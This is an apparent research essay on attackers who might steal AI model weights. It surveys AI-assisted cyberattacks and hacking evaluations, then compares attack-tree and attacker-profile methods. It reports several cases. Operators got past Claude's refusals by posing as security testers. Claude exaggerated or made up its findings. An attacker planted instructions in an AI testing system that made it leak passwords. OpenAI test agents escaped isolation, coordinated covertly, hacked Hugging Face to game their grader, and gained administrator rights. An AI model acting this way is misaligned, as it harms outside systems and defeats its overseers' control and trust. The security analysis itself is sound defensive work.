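In September 2025 Anthropic found that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

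People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators also had to get round Claude's training to refuse such work, which they did by posing as employees of security companies running a legitimate test.

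Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A state-sponsored group presumably had capable hackers already, so AI probably helped it mainly by letting it attack more targets at once. The campaign is therefore weak evidence about how much AI helps an attacker with little skill.

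### A low-skilled criminal and 600 firewalls

A February 2026 report from Amazon's security team, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, describes such an attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. (A firewall controls the traffic into and out of a network.) The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and got in because the firewalls' owners had left the login pages open to the internet and protected them with weak passwords.

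The attacker ran the tools and decided where to use them. The attacker once gave an AI service a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. The AI-written tools also broke in unusual conditions. Most attempts at anything beyond the simplest attacks failed, and the attacker then moved on to easier targets.

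AI gave this attacker far more reach across the internet but did little to help it persist against any one victim. The attacker abandoned well-defended targets, and a company that guards its weights well would be one. But the case is almost a year old, and newer models need much less help when a plan goes wrong.

### Attacks since the summer of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to cause a surge in attacks well before it saw one. As of 3 November, officials had not seen the exploitation of software flaws rise in line with the number of flaws AI was finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven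 attacks*). The two statements are compatible, since attackers may be using AI for break-ins they could already have carried out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly political parties, media organisations and their suppliers. The activist ran the campaign for a month using stolen AI accounts.

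Another group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, had agents search for flaws around the clock. One of its programs produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. At that rate, a group would need about four months to find 50, which RAND gives as an example of a number that monitoring and layered defences might not stop. However, some might prove useless, and few might affect the software that a particular AI company uses.

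A third case comes closer to weight theft. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Using a model is also less valuable to an attacker than having its weights, but the case shows how quickly one attacker can now target many companies in an industry.

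Anthropic concludes that state hackers and other attackers now differ mainly in intent, because AI has given both the same advanced capabilities. Its cases support a narrower claim. Anthropic selected them for being notable, and it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The conclusion also applies only to hacking. The French activist may have matched some state hackers at breaking into websites, but could not have ordered a data centre to grant access.

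### Tests of AI hacking ability

The newest measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models on cyber ranges, simulated networks it builds for the models to try to take over. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, with no human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

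Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's older ranges, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one themselves. Only eight months earlier, AISI had reported the first success by any model on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on a test that uses real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still did not solve most of the challenges.

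AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so its results show what the models can do for someone who has removed or avoided them, which is more than an ordinary customer would get. Hacking skill also may not speed up the copying of stolen weights. An agent might break in within five hours, but a tight limit on outgoing data could still make the copying take months.

### How much AI helps beginners

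A test of what a model can do alone doesn't show how much it helps a person. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half with AI chatbots and half without.

On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Differences this large could easily have arisen by chance in a trial of this size, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point.

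These results soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had been given eight hours for the harder challenges. The researchers included no real hacking knowledge in their instructions to the agent and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

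The second study shows that the person directing the agent no longer needs to understand the attack, at least when nobody is defending the target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that their challenges had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond. Because the second study had no group of novices, it doesn't measure how often a beginner would succeed.

A contest held by Hack The Box, a hacking-training company, provides contrary evidence. It compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI brought large gains to experienced teams but weaker results to less-skilled ones. The AI teams had registered separately, so they may have differed from the others in ways besides their use of AI. The contest also tested people supervising agents available by early March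 2026. A supervisor's lack of skill should matter less as agents need less supervision, and the models that solved Zero Energy needed none.

### Whether AI levels skill or rewards money

AI assistance could plausibly change the differences between attackers in two ways. It may bring nearly everyone up to a similar level of skill, so that access, patience and legal reach matter more. Or attackers may buy skill in the form of computing power, so that the richest are also the most skilled.

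The two predictions lead to different comparisons between the criminal group and the contractor with a login. The group scored 4 for skill, 1 for access and 2 for patience, and the contractor scored 2, 4 and 3. If AI raises everyone's skill to at least 4, the contractor dominates the group, because it matches the group on skill and still scores higher on access and patience. If AI turns money into skill, the richer group might rise to 5 and the contractor only to 3, and the two would remain incomparable.

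Neither prediction would make attackers much easier to put in a single ranking. If everyone had the same skill, or if skill always matched budget, a profile would have six separate attributes instead of seven. In the earlier model with a correlation of 0.5, that change would raise the share of attacker pairs that can be ranked from 25 percent to 29 percent.

The best evidence that money buys skill comes from AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used on each attempt, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress. If the pattern held for real attacks, an attacker who spent $1 million on computing power would be only two such increments ahead of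 one who spent $10,000, and would have to spend $100 million to gain another two.

Attackers can therefore buy skill, but each further gain costs much more than the last. Extra spending doesn't help against easy targets, so a millionaire has no advantage over a student when $20 is enough to solve every challenge. Against well-defended weights, where cheap attempts fail, the richer attacker could keep trying for longer and might succeed.

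The choice of model may matter more than either prediction implies. An attacker limited to GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might have to spend far more to match an attacker with GPT-6 Astra, and might not be able to match it at all.

Both predictions seem partly right. AI is evening out attackers' skill against ordinary companies with weak passwords and old software. Attackers will probably still differ in skill against the best-defended targets, depending on their budgets and which models they can use.

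### What restricting the strongest models does

AI companies decide who may use their strongest hacking models and for what. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users, partly to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use similar models.

This kind of head start can be short. About a month later, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company's supervision, take longer to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that they trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps as quickly.

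An assessment by the American standards agency NIST supports that caution. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, so anyone with enough computers could already run a model that sometimes takes over a small, weakly defended network on its own.

Restricting access therefore delays the levelling of skill by some months but probably doesn't prevent it. During those months, an attacker's skill depends partly on whether they have permission to use the best models. This weakens the link between money and skill, because a rich criminal who cannot get the best model has to spend the money on a worse one. Some attackers get around the restrictions, however. The NCSC says that attackers also use illegal resellers, and Anthropic found groups that steal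 and sell AI accounts. A stolen account usually still has the model's safeguards, so it is less useful to an attacker than an unrestricted copy.

Attackers could also gain hacking skill from AI through legal power or insider access instead of money. A government with legal power over an AI developer might order it to provide an unrestricted model, and an employee might have one for work. A thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model in private, so attackers have an extra reason to steal the weights of the models that are best at hacking.

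### AI agents with access of their own

An AI developer also gives its own AI agents access to its network. They write code, run experiments and take tests there, so an agent that misbehaves already has access that an outside hacker would have to gain.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages before the attack, over 90 percent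 quickly joined.

The agents reached the open internet, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moved further into its systems. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator rights over a store of software packages. OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July, but METR's investigation did not cover that period.

The agents seemed to be trying to get a passing score. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to trick the program that graded them. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the results to help the group. Some even ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

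METR inferred these motives from about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read the records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

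The table compares these agents with a typical human insider.

| Attribute | Human insider | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Often modest | High |
| Access | A login, and often a badge | Some internal software systems |
| Persistence | Usually one attempt | Hundreds of agents trying in parallel |
| Patience | Possibly years | Days for a single agent |
| Physical reach | Some | None |
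| Loss if identified | Job and perhaps liberty | No job or liberty to lose |

A skilled AI agent inside a company's network comes close to the attacker in RAND's OC3 scores, who combines the abilities of a crime syndicate and an employee. It still has less access than the insider RAND had in mind, a senior researcher, because OpenAI had not given these agents a researcher's permissions.

The entry for patience may be too low for agents as a group. Many of the agents stopped running around the start of 12 July, and the attack then slowed. But later agents can continue the work by reading messages that earlier agents left. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

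In another case, on 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its own research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

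These incidents are good evidence that agents can get well beyond the systems their developers meant them to use, but much weaker evidence that agents would steal weights. The OpenAI agents were trying to raise their score, and a copy of a model's weights would have done little to help. They were also taking a hacking test, which may have made an attack more likely than during ordinary office work.

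An outsider could supply the missing motive. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies had earlier planted instructions in one AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the passwords it held. Unlike an employee, the system did not need to be bribed and could not be deterred by the threat of losing a job. An outsider's potential gain depends on what the hijacked agent can access, so a developer should grade an agent that edits documents separately from one that maintains the servers where the weights are stored, even if both run on the same model.

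## Attack trees and models built from attacker attributes

A defender who has graded several attackers, from a spy agency to a hijacked AI agent, still has to work out which of them could steal the weights. One way is to draw an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that could achieve it. The defender can then write down what each step requires and compare those requirements with each attacker's profile.

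### How an attack tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. Below it are four ways to do that: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so opening the safe is an OR goal. Overhearing the combination is an AND goal, which requires every step below it: the thief has to listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

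The analyst gives each of the lowest steps a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR goal is possible if at least one of its options is, and an AND goal is possible only if all its steps are. If the values are costs, an OR goal costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND goal costs the sum of its steps.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If that person gets a pay rise and the bribe goes up to $80,000, the thief's cost rises only to $60,000, because threatening the person is now cheaper than bribing them. A defender who looked only at bribery would think the cost of the attack had risen by $60,000, when it had risen by $40,000.

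Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. The tree included much easier ways to read a message than breaking the encryption, such as recording the password as the user typed it, though users worried about the length of their encryption keys.

A defender still has to combine a tree like this with knowledge of the attackers. Schneier's examples are organised criminals, who may be willing to go to prison, and bored graduate students, who usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. A defender worried only about the students can ignore the branches for bribery and blackmail.

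### Removing the steps an attacker cannot take

A tree that includes every conceivable attack describes an attacker who can do anything. Lenin, Willemson and Sari, in *Attacker profiling in quantitative security assessment based on attack trees*, prune the tree by removing whatever a particular attacker cannot do. Their profile has three values: budget, skill and available time. Each step in the tree has a matching cost, difficulty and minimum time. An attacker can carry out a set of steps if:

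- the budget covers the total cost of the steps,
- the attacker's skill at least matches the difficulty of each step, and
- the available time is at least as long as each step needs.

Costs add up because an attacker who spends money on one step cannot spend it on the next. Skill can be reused. Time should also add up when the steps happen in sequence, but Lenin and colleagues assume that the attacker launches all the steps at once, so someone with one day could carry out ten one-day steps. That assumption doesn't suit weight theft, since a thief has to get in before copying anything. Their time scale also stops at days, so the XZ attacker would get the same time rating as someone with only a weekend available.

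After pruning the tree, their program looks for the most profitable set of remaining steps. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra step, and an earlier exact method could handle only trees with about 20 lowest-level steps in a reasonable time. Lenin and colleagues therefore use an approximate search, which they ran on random trees with up to 100 such steps. Checking the attacker's profile added little computing time for each attacker. The search can miss an attack, so finding none does not prove that none exists. The tests measured speed on random trees, so they are not evidence that the method predicts real attacks.

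Keeping the attacker's properties separate from the system's makes both easier to update. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, in *TRESPASS*, imagine a company that estimated that an amateur attacker had a 20 percent chance of completing an attack step. If a national security agency then becomes interested in the system, and the company has also patched it, nobody knows how to change the figure. If the company had recorded the attacker's skill and the step's difficulty separately, it could update each one.

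The separation can also save work. RAND's experts made 190 judgements, one for each pairing of 38 techniques with five categories of attacker. Each further category would need another 38. Setting a threshold for every technique on seven attributes would take 266 judgements, but each attacker would then need only seven grades. By this count, profiles need fewer judgements than categories when a defender considers nine or more attackers.

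The rule for comparing skill with difficulty can change the result. Under a threshold rule, a step is possible only if the attacker's skill is at least as high as its difficulty. Pieters and colleagues also consider a logistic rule, in which the chance of success is

P = e^(β−δ) / (1 + e^(β−δ))

where β is skill and δ is difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. In their example, an attacker can either take a route with two steps or crack a password. The threshold rule allows only the two-step route. Under the logistic rule, the two steps have chances of 50 and 62 percent, so the route works 31 percent of the time, while cracking the password works 38 percent of the time. The attacker's best option is one that the threshold rule removed. Thresholds are easier to explain, but they can hide a persistent attacker, since three independent attempts at 38 percent succeed at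 least once 76 percent of the time.

### Simulated attackers in ADVISE

*Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, by LeMay, Ford and colleagues, simulates an attacker who chooses one step at a time. Each step requires certain access, knowledge or skill, and has a cost, a duration, a chance of success and a chance of detection. The attacker's profile records their skills, their initial access and knowledge, how much they value each goal, how many steps ahead they plan, and how much they care about cost, payoff and detection. The attacker can also choose not to act if no step is attractive.

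LeMay and colleagues used the method to compare two designs for a network that controls industrial equipment, such as a power grid. The second design added a buffer network between the office computers and the control systems, and moved a database of operating records into that buffer network.

| Simulated attacker | Target | Effect of the buffer network |
|---|---|---|
| Nation state | Records | The theft took longer |
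| Lone hacker | Records | The extra steps deterred the attack |
| Disgruntled employee | Records | The employee lacked the skill to continue |
| Disgruntled system administrator | Records | None |
| Terrorist organisation | Control server | None |

In the first design, the employee reached the records much faster than the nation state, because the employee could log in to the office network and the state had to break into it. In the second design, only the state reached them. One change to the network reversed the order of the two attackers, as one would expect if no single ranking of attackers holds.

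The analysts chose the numbers behind this result, so it shows that plausible assumptions can produce such reversals, but not how often they happen. The simulation also covered only 500 minutes, and all five attackers planned four steps ahead, so it could not show any advantage the nation state might gain from waiting for years.

### Why several attributes give several answers

If an attack tree records only costs, the value at the top is the cost of the cheapest attack. There may be no single best attack when each step has several values.

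| Way in | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe an employee | $500,000 | 2 months |
| Earn trust at a supplier | $300,000 | 24 months |
| Develop a custom attack | $800,000 | 4 months |

The custom attack takes more money and more time than the bribe, so an attacker who cares only about those two things has no reason to choose it. The bribe is faster than earning trust but costs more, so neither is better on both measures. The bribe and earning trust therefore form a Pareto front, the set of options left after removing every option that another one beats.

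If copying the weights then takes another $100,000 and three months, the front for the whole theft is $600,000 in 5 months or $400,000 in 27 months. An attacker with $700,000 and six months can take only the first route, and one with $450,000 and three years can take only the second. A defender who knew only that the cheapest theft costs $400,000 might think there were more than two years to respond.

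Analysts can still get a single number if they fix the other attributes first, as Schneier did by looking for the cheapest attack that needed no special equipment. *ATM* (2023) presents a formal language for asking questions about cost, probability and skill in attack trees.

Dropping the custom attack is safe only if money and time are all that matter. If the custom attack were much less likely than a bribe to expose the attacker, a cautious agency might prefer it, and it would belong on the Pareto front.

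### Four paths and four attackers

Suppose an AI developer keeps its weights in a rented data centre abroad. A limit on outgoing data means that copying the weights over the internet takes three months. There are four paths to a usable copy:

- **Remote intrusion.** The attacker breaks in over the internet and reaches the weights, which takes six months and $3 million, and then copies them out.
- **Copying by staff.** The attacker uses an existing permission to read the weights and copies them out.
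- **Long-earned trust at a supplier.** The attacker spends two years and $200,000 becoming a trusted maintainer of software that the developer uses. Planting a backdoor and reaching the weights takes another six months and $200,000, and then the attacker copies the weights out.
- **Legal order to the host.** The attacker orders the data centre's operator to cooperate, which takes a month. The operator's administrator then copies the unencrypted weights to a portable drive.

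An attacker needs only one of the four paths but must complete every step in it. The money and time a path requires are the totals across its steps. For skill, access and legal reach, a path requires the highest grade that any of its steps requires. Grades run from 1 to 5, and a threshold of 1 means the path needs nothing special.

| Path | Skill | Money | Time | Access to the weights | Legal reach over the host |
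|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | 5 | $3,010,000 | 9 months | 1 | 1 |
| Copying by staff | 2 | $10,000 | 3 months | 5 | 1 |
| Trust at a supplier | 4 | $410,000 | 33 months | 1 | 1 |
| Legal order | 2 | $30,000 | 1 month | 1 | 5 |

An attacker can take a path if they meet every threshold in its row.

| Attacker | Skill | Money | Time | Access to the weights | Legal reach over the host | Open paths |
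|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | 3 | $50,000 | 12 months | 5 | 1 | Copying by staff |
| Patient small team | 4 | $500,000 | 36 months | 1 | 1 | Trust at a supplier |
| Foreign agency | 5 | $10 million | 72 months | 1 | 1 | Remote intrusion; trust at a supplier |
| Host government | 2 | $5 million | 36 months | 1 | 5 | Legal order |

If these attackers fitted a single ranking, every path open to one attacker would also be open to those ranked above it. That is true of only one of the six pairs. The agency dominates the small team, so it can use every path the team can. The other five pairs have no path in common. A developer that closed both of the agency's paths would also stop the team, but the engineer and the host government could still take the weights.

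If the developer removed that supplier's software, it would close the supplier path and shut out the small team. The agency could still break in remotely, and the engineer and the host government would be unaffected. Closing the remote path instead would shut out nobody, but the agency would have to go through the supplier, which would take it 33 months instead of nine.

Three of the paths share the copying step, so a change to that step affects several attackers at once. If a tighter limit made copying take 30 months, the engineer and the team would run out of time. The agency would still have enough time, and the host government would be unaffected because it uses a portable drive.

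Attackers can also work together. If encryption on the chips raised the skill needed for the legal path to 5, only the host government and the agency together could take it.

These tables cover ability alone, so the defender still has to consider willingness.

### What adding up attributes assumes

Some schemes combine an attacker's attributes into a total. Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calls this total attack potential. An evaluator who finds a weakness scores five factors according to what an attacker would need to exploit it, then adds up the points. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, gives the point ranges.

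| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-made tools) |

The total determines the level of attacker needed, such as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. In one type of evaluation, a product fails if an attacker below Moderate could exploit any of its weaknesses. The evaluator reports weaknesses that only stronger attackers could exploit, but the product can still pass.

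An attack that takes a layman more than six months but needs no secrets, special equipment or rare opportunity scores 19. One that takes less than a week but requires several experts with critical secret knowledge scores 1 + 8 + 11 = 20. The scores are almost equal, although a patient amateur could carry out only the first attack, and well-informed experts in a hurry could carry out only the second.

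Adding up points therefore assumes that strength in one attribute makes up for weakness in another, at a rate set by the points. This is sometimes reasonable. Lenin and colleagues point out that a less skilled attacker with enough time may be as likely to succeed as a more skilled one in a hurry.

Adding the grades for skill, access and legal reach fails badly in the worked example. The engineer's total is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, while the legal order requires 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, so by that measure the engineer could order a foreign data centre to hand over the weights. The host government's total is 8, which meets the total required for copying by staff, although the government employs nobody at the developer.

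A certificate has to be either granted or refused, and a total gives different evaluators a common basis for deciding. Common Criteria also requires evaluators to report the separate values for each weakness, so anyone with the full report can still see whether an attack needs time or expertise. The version for smart cards has an entry for attacks that are "not practical" because nobody could finish them in useful time. Presumably an attacker's other strengths cannot make up for the lack of time, so this entry works like a threshold.

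The choice of factors also depends on the product. The smart card version counts the cards an attacker needs, mainly because physical attacks destroy some of them. GlobalPlatform notes that this count is not really relevant to remote attacks. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists time, expertise, knowledge, samples, equipment and opportunity. None of these lists includes legal reach. The method may soon spread to AI, since ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), an international standards group, has a project on applying attack potential to technology based on deep learning.

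### Lists of attacker types

Other schemes start with types of people. Intel's Threat Agent Library has 22 types, including competitors, disgruntled employees, organised criminals and government spies. Shostack (2014) reports in *Threat Modeling* that Intel keeps the complete library confidential, though the US Department of Homeland Security has used a version with 16 types.

These names are easy to remember but, like the labels in Sandia's older models, they leave much about the attacker unspecified. Shostack warns that people using such lists soon start arguing about what each type can do. For example, a "terrorist" might have a state sponsor and access to government laboratories. People who settle that argument by writing down the terrorist's resources have begun to write a profile.

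Shostack also reprints attacker descriptions that Microsoft staff wrote between 1999 and 2003. The staff analysed FBI data on cyberattacks and found that the attackers clustered best on two attributes, motivation and skill. Four motivations and four levels of skill allow 16 combinations, but the staff described only eight attackers. This gives some support to using a profile of attributes, because skill alone did not separate the attackers well enough. It also gives some support to a single ranking, because many of the possible combinations were apparently rare or not worth distinguishing.

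The least skilled of the eight, a student vandal, has "no clue" how his attacks work but is persistent and has plenty of time. But the data are more than 20 years old and presumably include only attacks the FBI knew about.

### STIX and Zhang's six attributes

STIX is a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats. Zhang describes its labels for an attacker's type, role and sophistication. The sophistication label has seven levels, from "none" to "strategic". An analyst can use the labels to record, for example, that an attacker is a criminal who writes malware and has expert skill. Zhang thinks the labels are useful for sharing records but were not designed as a scale for deciding how to test a model.

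Zhang's own taxonomy, which classifies people who misuse models with public weights, comes closer to an attacker profile. It grades them on technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, so there are 12,500 possible profiles. Zhang does not add the grades up, and an analyst who is unsure of a grade can enter a range of tiers.

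A developer would need to change the taxonomy before using it for weight theft. The highest tier for time starts at six months, so the XZ attacker, who prepared for 28 months, would get the same grade as someone who prepared for seven months. The highest tier for money starts at $10 million, which puts nearly all of RAND's range for OC5 into one tier.

Counting insider access as infrastructure is a bigger problem. An employee with administrator rights belongs in the second tier, because the employer could withdraw those rights. The small criminal group in Zhang's example, which rents its hacking tools and servers, is in the third. A developer that used these grades would rank the group above its own administrator on the only attribute that covers access to its systems. The taxonomy also has no attribute for legal reach or risk tolerance. These omissions matter less for Zhang's purpose, since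 nobody has to break in or issue an order to get weights that are free to download.

### Wrong thresholds and missing paths

The thresholds in a tree are mostly guesses, and some results depend heavily on them. The small team in the worked example has $500,000, and the supplier path costs $410,000. If that figure is half the true cost, as the XZ estimate may be, the team has no open path. Doubling the cost of the legal order, however, would change nothing. A defender can find the guesses that matter by changing each one in turn and seeing whether any attacker's open paths change.

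More attributes also mean more chances to be wrong. Suppose an analyst has a 90 percent chance of judging correctly whether an attacker meets any one threshold, and the mistakes are independent. If the attacker meets every threshold on a path, the analyst will wrongly rule the attacker out 10 percent of the time when the path has one threshold, 41 percent when it has five, and 52 percent when it has seven. The opposite mistake is rarer. An attacker who falls short on exactly one of five thresholds will seem able to take the path only 7 percent of the time. Detailed profiles therefore tend to make defenders overlook attackers who could succeed.

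One remedy is to use ranges, as Zhang allows, and to treat a path as open unless the attacker clearly falls short, though this will produce more false alarms. Another is to leave out thresholds that make no difference. In the worked example, copying the weights as a member of staff needs only a threshold for access, and using the legal order needs only one for legal reach.

Neither remedy helps with a path that nobody has thought of. Schneier admits that an analyst may always forget an attack, and recommends having other people add to the tree, possibly over several months. Even so, few companies before 2024 would have thought to include a branch for gaining the trust of a compression tool's unpaid maintainer, as the XZ Utils attacker did.

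RAND's list of 38 techniques could also have gaps, so the possibility of gaps is no reason to prefer categories to profiles. But the gaps may not affect all attackers equally. If hackers draw the tree, they will probably think of more ways to break into a network than ways to use a court order, which would make the host government look weaker than it is.

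## Whether state resources justify a single ranking

The four attackers in the worked example had few paths in common because the example gave each a different strength. Supporters of ranked tiers can reply that the strongest real attackers aren't limited to one strength. A leading state's intelligence agencies have money, hackers, spies and time, so a defender who prepares for them may not need to know how a lone engineer compares with a criminal group.

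### The argument for ranked tiers

RAND defends its single scale only briefly, but its report contains most of what a fuller argument needs:

1. Leading states have money, skill, time, spies and legal cover together.
2. They can buy or recruit whatever they lack.
3. So they are at least as strong as every other attacker on every attribute.
4. So a defence that stops them also stops everyone else.

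Even if all this is true, it establishes only who belongs at the top. Suppose a state dominates four other attackers, none of whom dominates another. The state comes first, but the other four can follow in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and the argument gives no reason to prefer any of them. The order doesn't matter to a company that can already stop the state, but a company that will take years to get there has to decide which of the other four to stop first.

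Tiers also have practical advantages, whatever attackers are like. METR's comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published such policies. Zhang found that some of them use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" for the people who might misuse their models, without defining those labels. When a numbered level has a published definition, companies, governments and critics can at least debate the same definition.

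Separate attributes could make comparison harder if everyone chose their own. Zhang gives the example of ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. Correlations between six agencies' ratings were only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different attributes. Two AI companies that each wrote their own attacker profiles could be just as hard to compare. A standard list of attributes would avoid much of this problem without a ranking, but none for weight theft is in common use, whereas several companies already refer to RAND's levels.

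### Total resources and a single operation

A few states have far more resources for hacking than any criminal group. RAND cites a statement by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and a 2020 budget of at least $3.7 billion for the US Department of Defense's cyber operations.

A developer faces only the part of these resources that a state assigns to stealing its weights. A state that ran 100 OC4 operations in a year, each as large as RAND's definition allows, would need 10,000 people and $1 billion. One OC5 operation can cost the same $1 billion, so a state may have to give up many smaller operations to mount it. The state also has to divide its attention between the developer and other targets, such as foreign armies, ministries and weapons programmes. If it thinks the developer's model is barely better than one it can download for free, it may assign one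 hacker for a few weeks, which is an OC2 operation.

A criminal group that put all its resources into the same target could then be the more dangerous attacker. RAND's scale ranks operations, so it doesn't imply that every state attack is stronger than every criminal attack. But this also limits what the first premise can prove. A developer can infer from a state's total resources how large an attack could become, but much less about the attack it will face this year.

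The size an operation could reach still matters for slow projects, such as a data centre that will open in three years. A state can expand a small operation when a model becomes more valuable to it, but a group of ten criminals cannot suddenly assign a thousand people.

### Attackers that a leading state may not dominate

The second premise works well for hacking tools and skilled staff, which states can buy or train. It works less well for access to a particular laboratory and for legal authority in another country, which states cannot reliably buy. The table lists three attackers who may have something a leading state lacks.

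| Attacker | Where it is ahead of the state | How the state could catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher at the developer | Permission to read the weights | Recruit that researcher or a colleague |
| Government of the country that hosts the weights | Power to give orders to the data centre | Persuade the host government to help |
| Criminals indifferent to arrest | Willingness to take risks | Decide that the weights are worth the risk |

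The researcher can start copying the weights today, while the state must first find someone willing to help. Suppose 20 people have permission to read the weights, and the state has an independent 2 percent chance of recruiting each of them within a year. Its chance of recruiting at least one is 33 percent. If only five people have permission, the chance is 10 percent. In both cases, the state would probably fail to match the researcher's access within a year, though it might reach the weights another way.

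Recruiting insiders may not set states apart from other attackers. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats highly feasible for all five OC categories, at least against algorithmic insights.

The host government's advantage is more durable. Even a major cyber power had no legal authority over the rented data centre in the earlier example.

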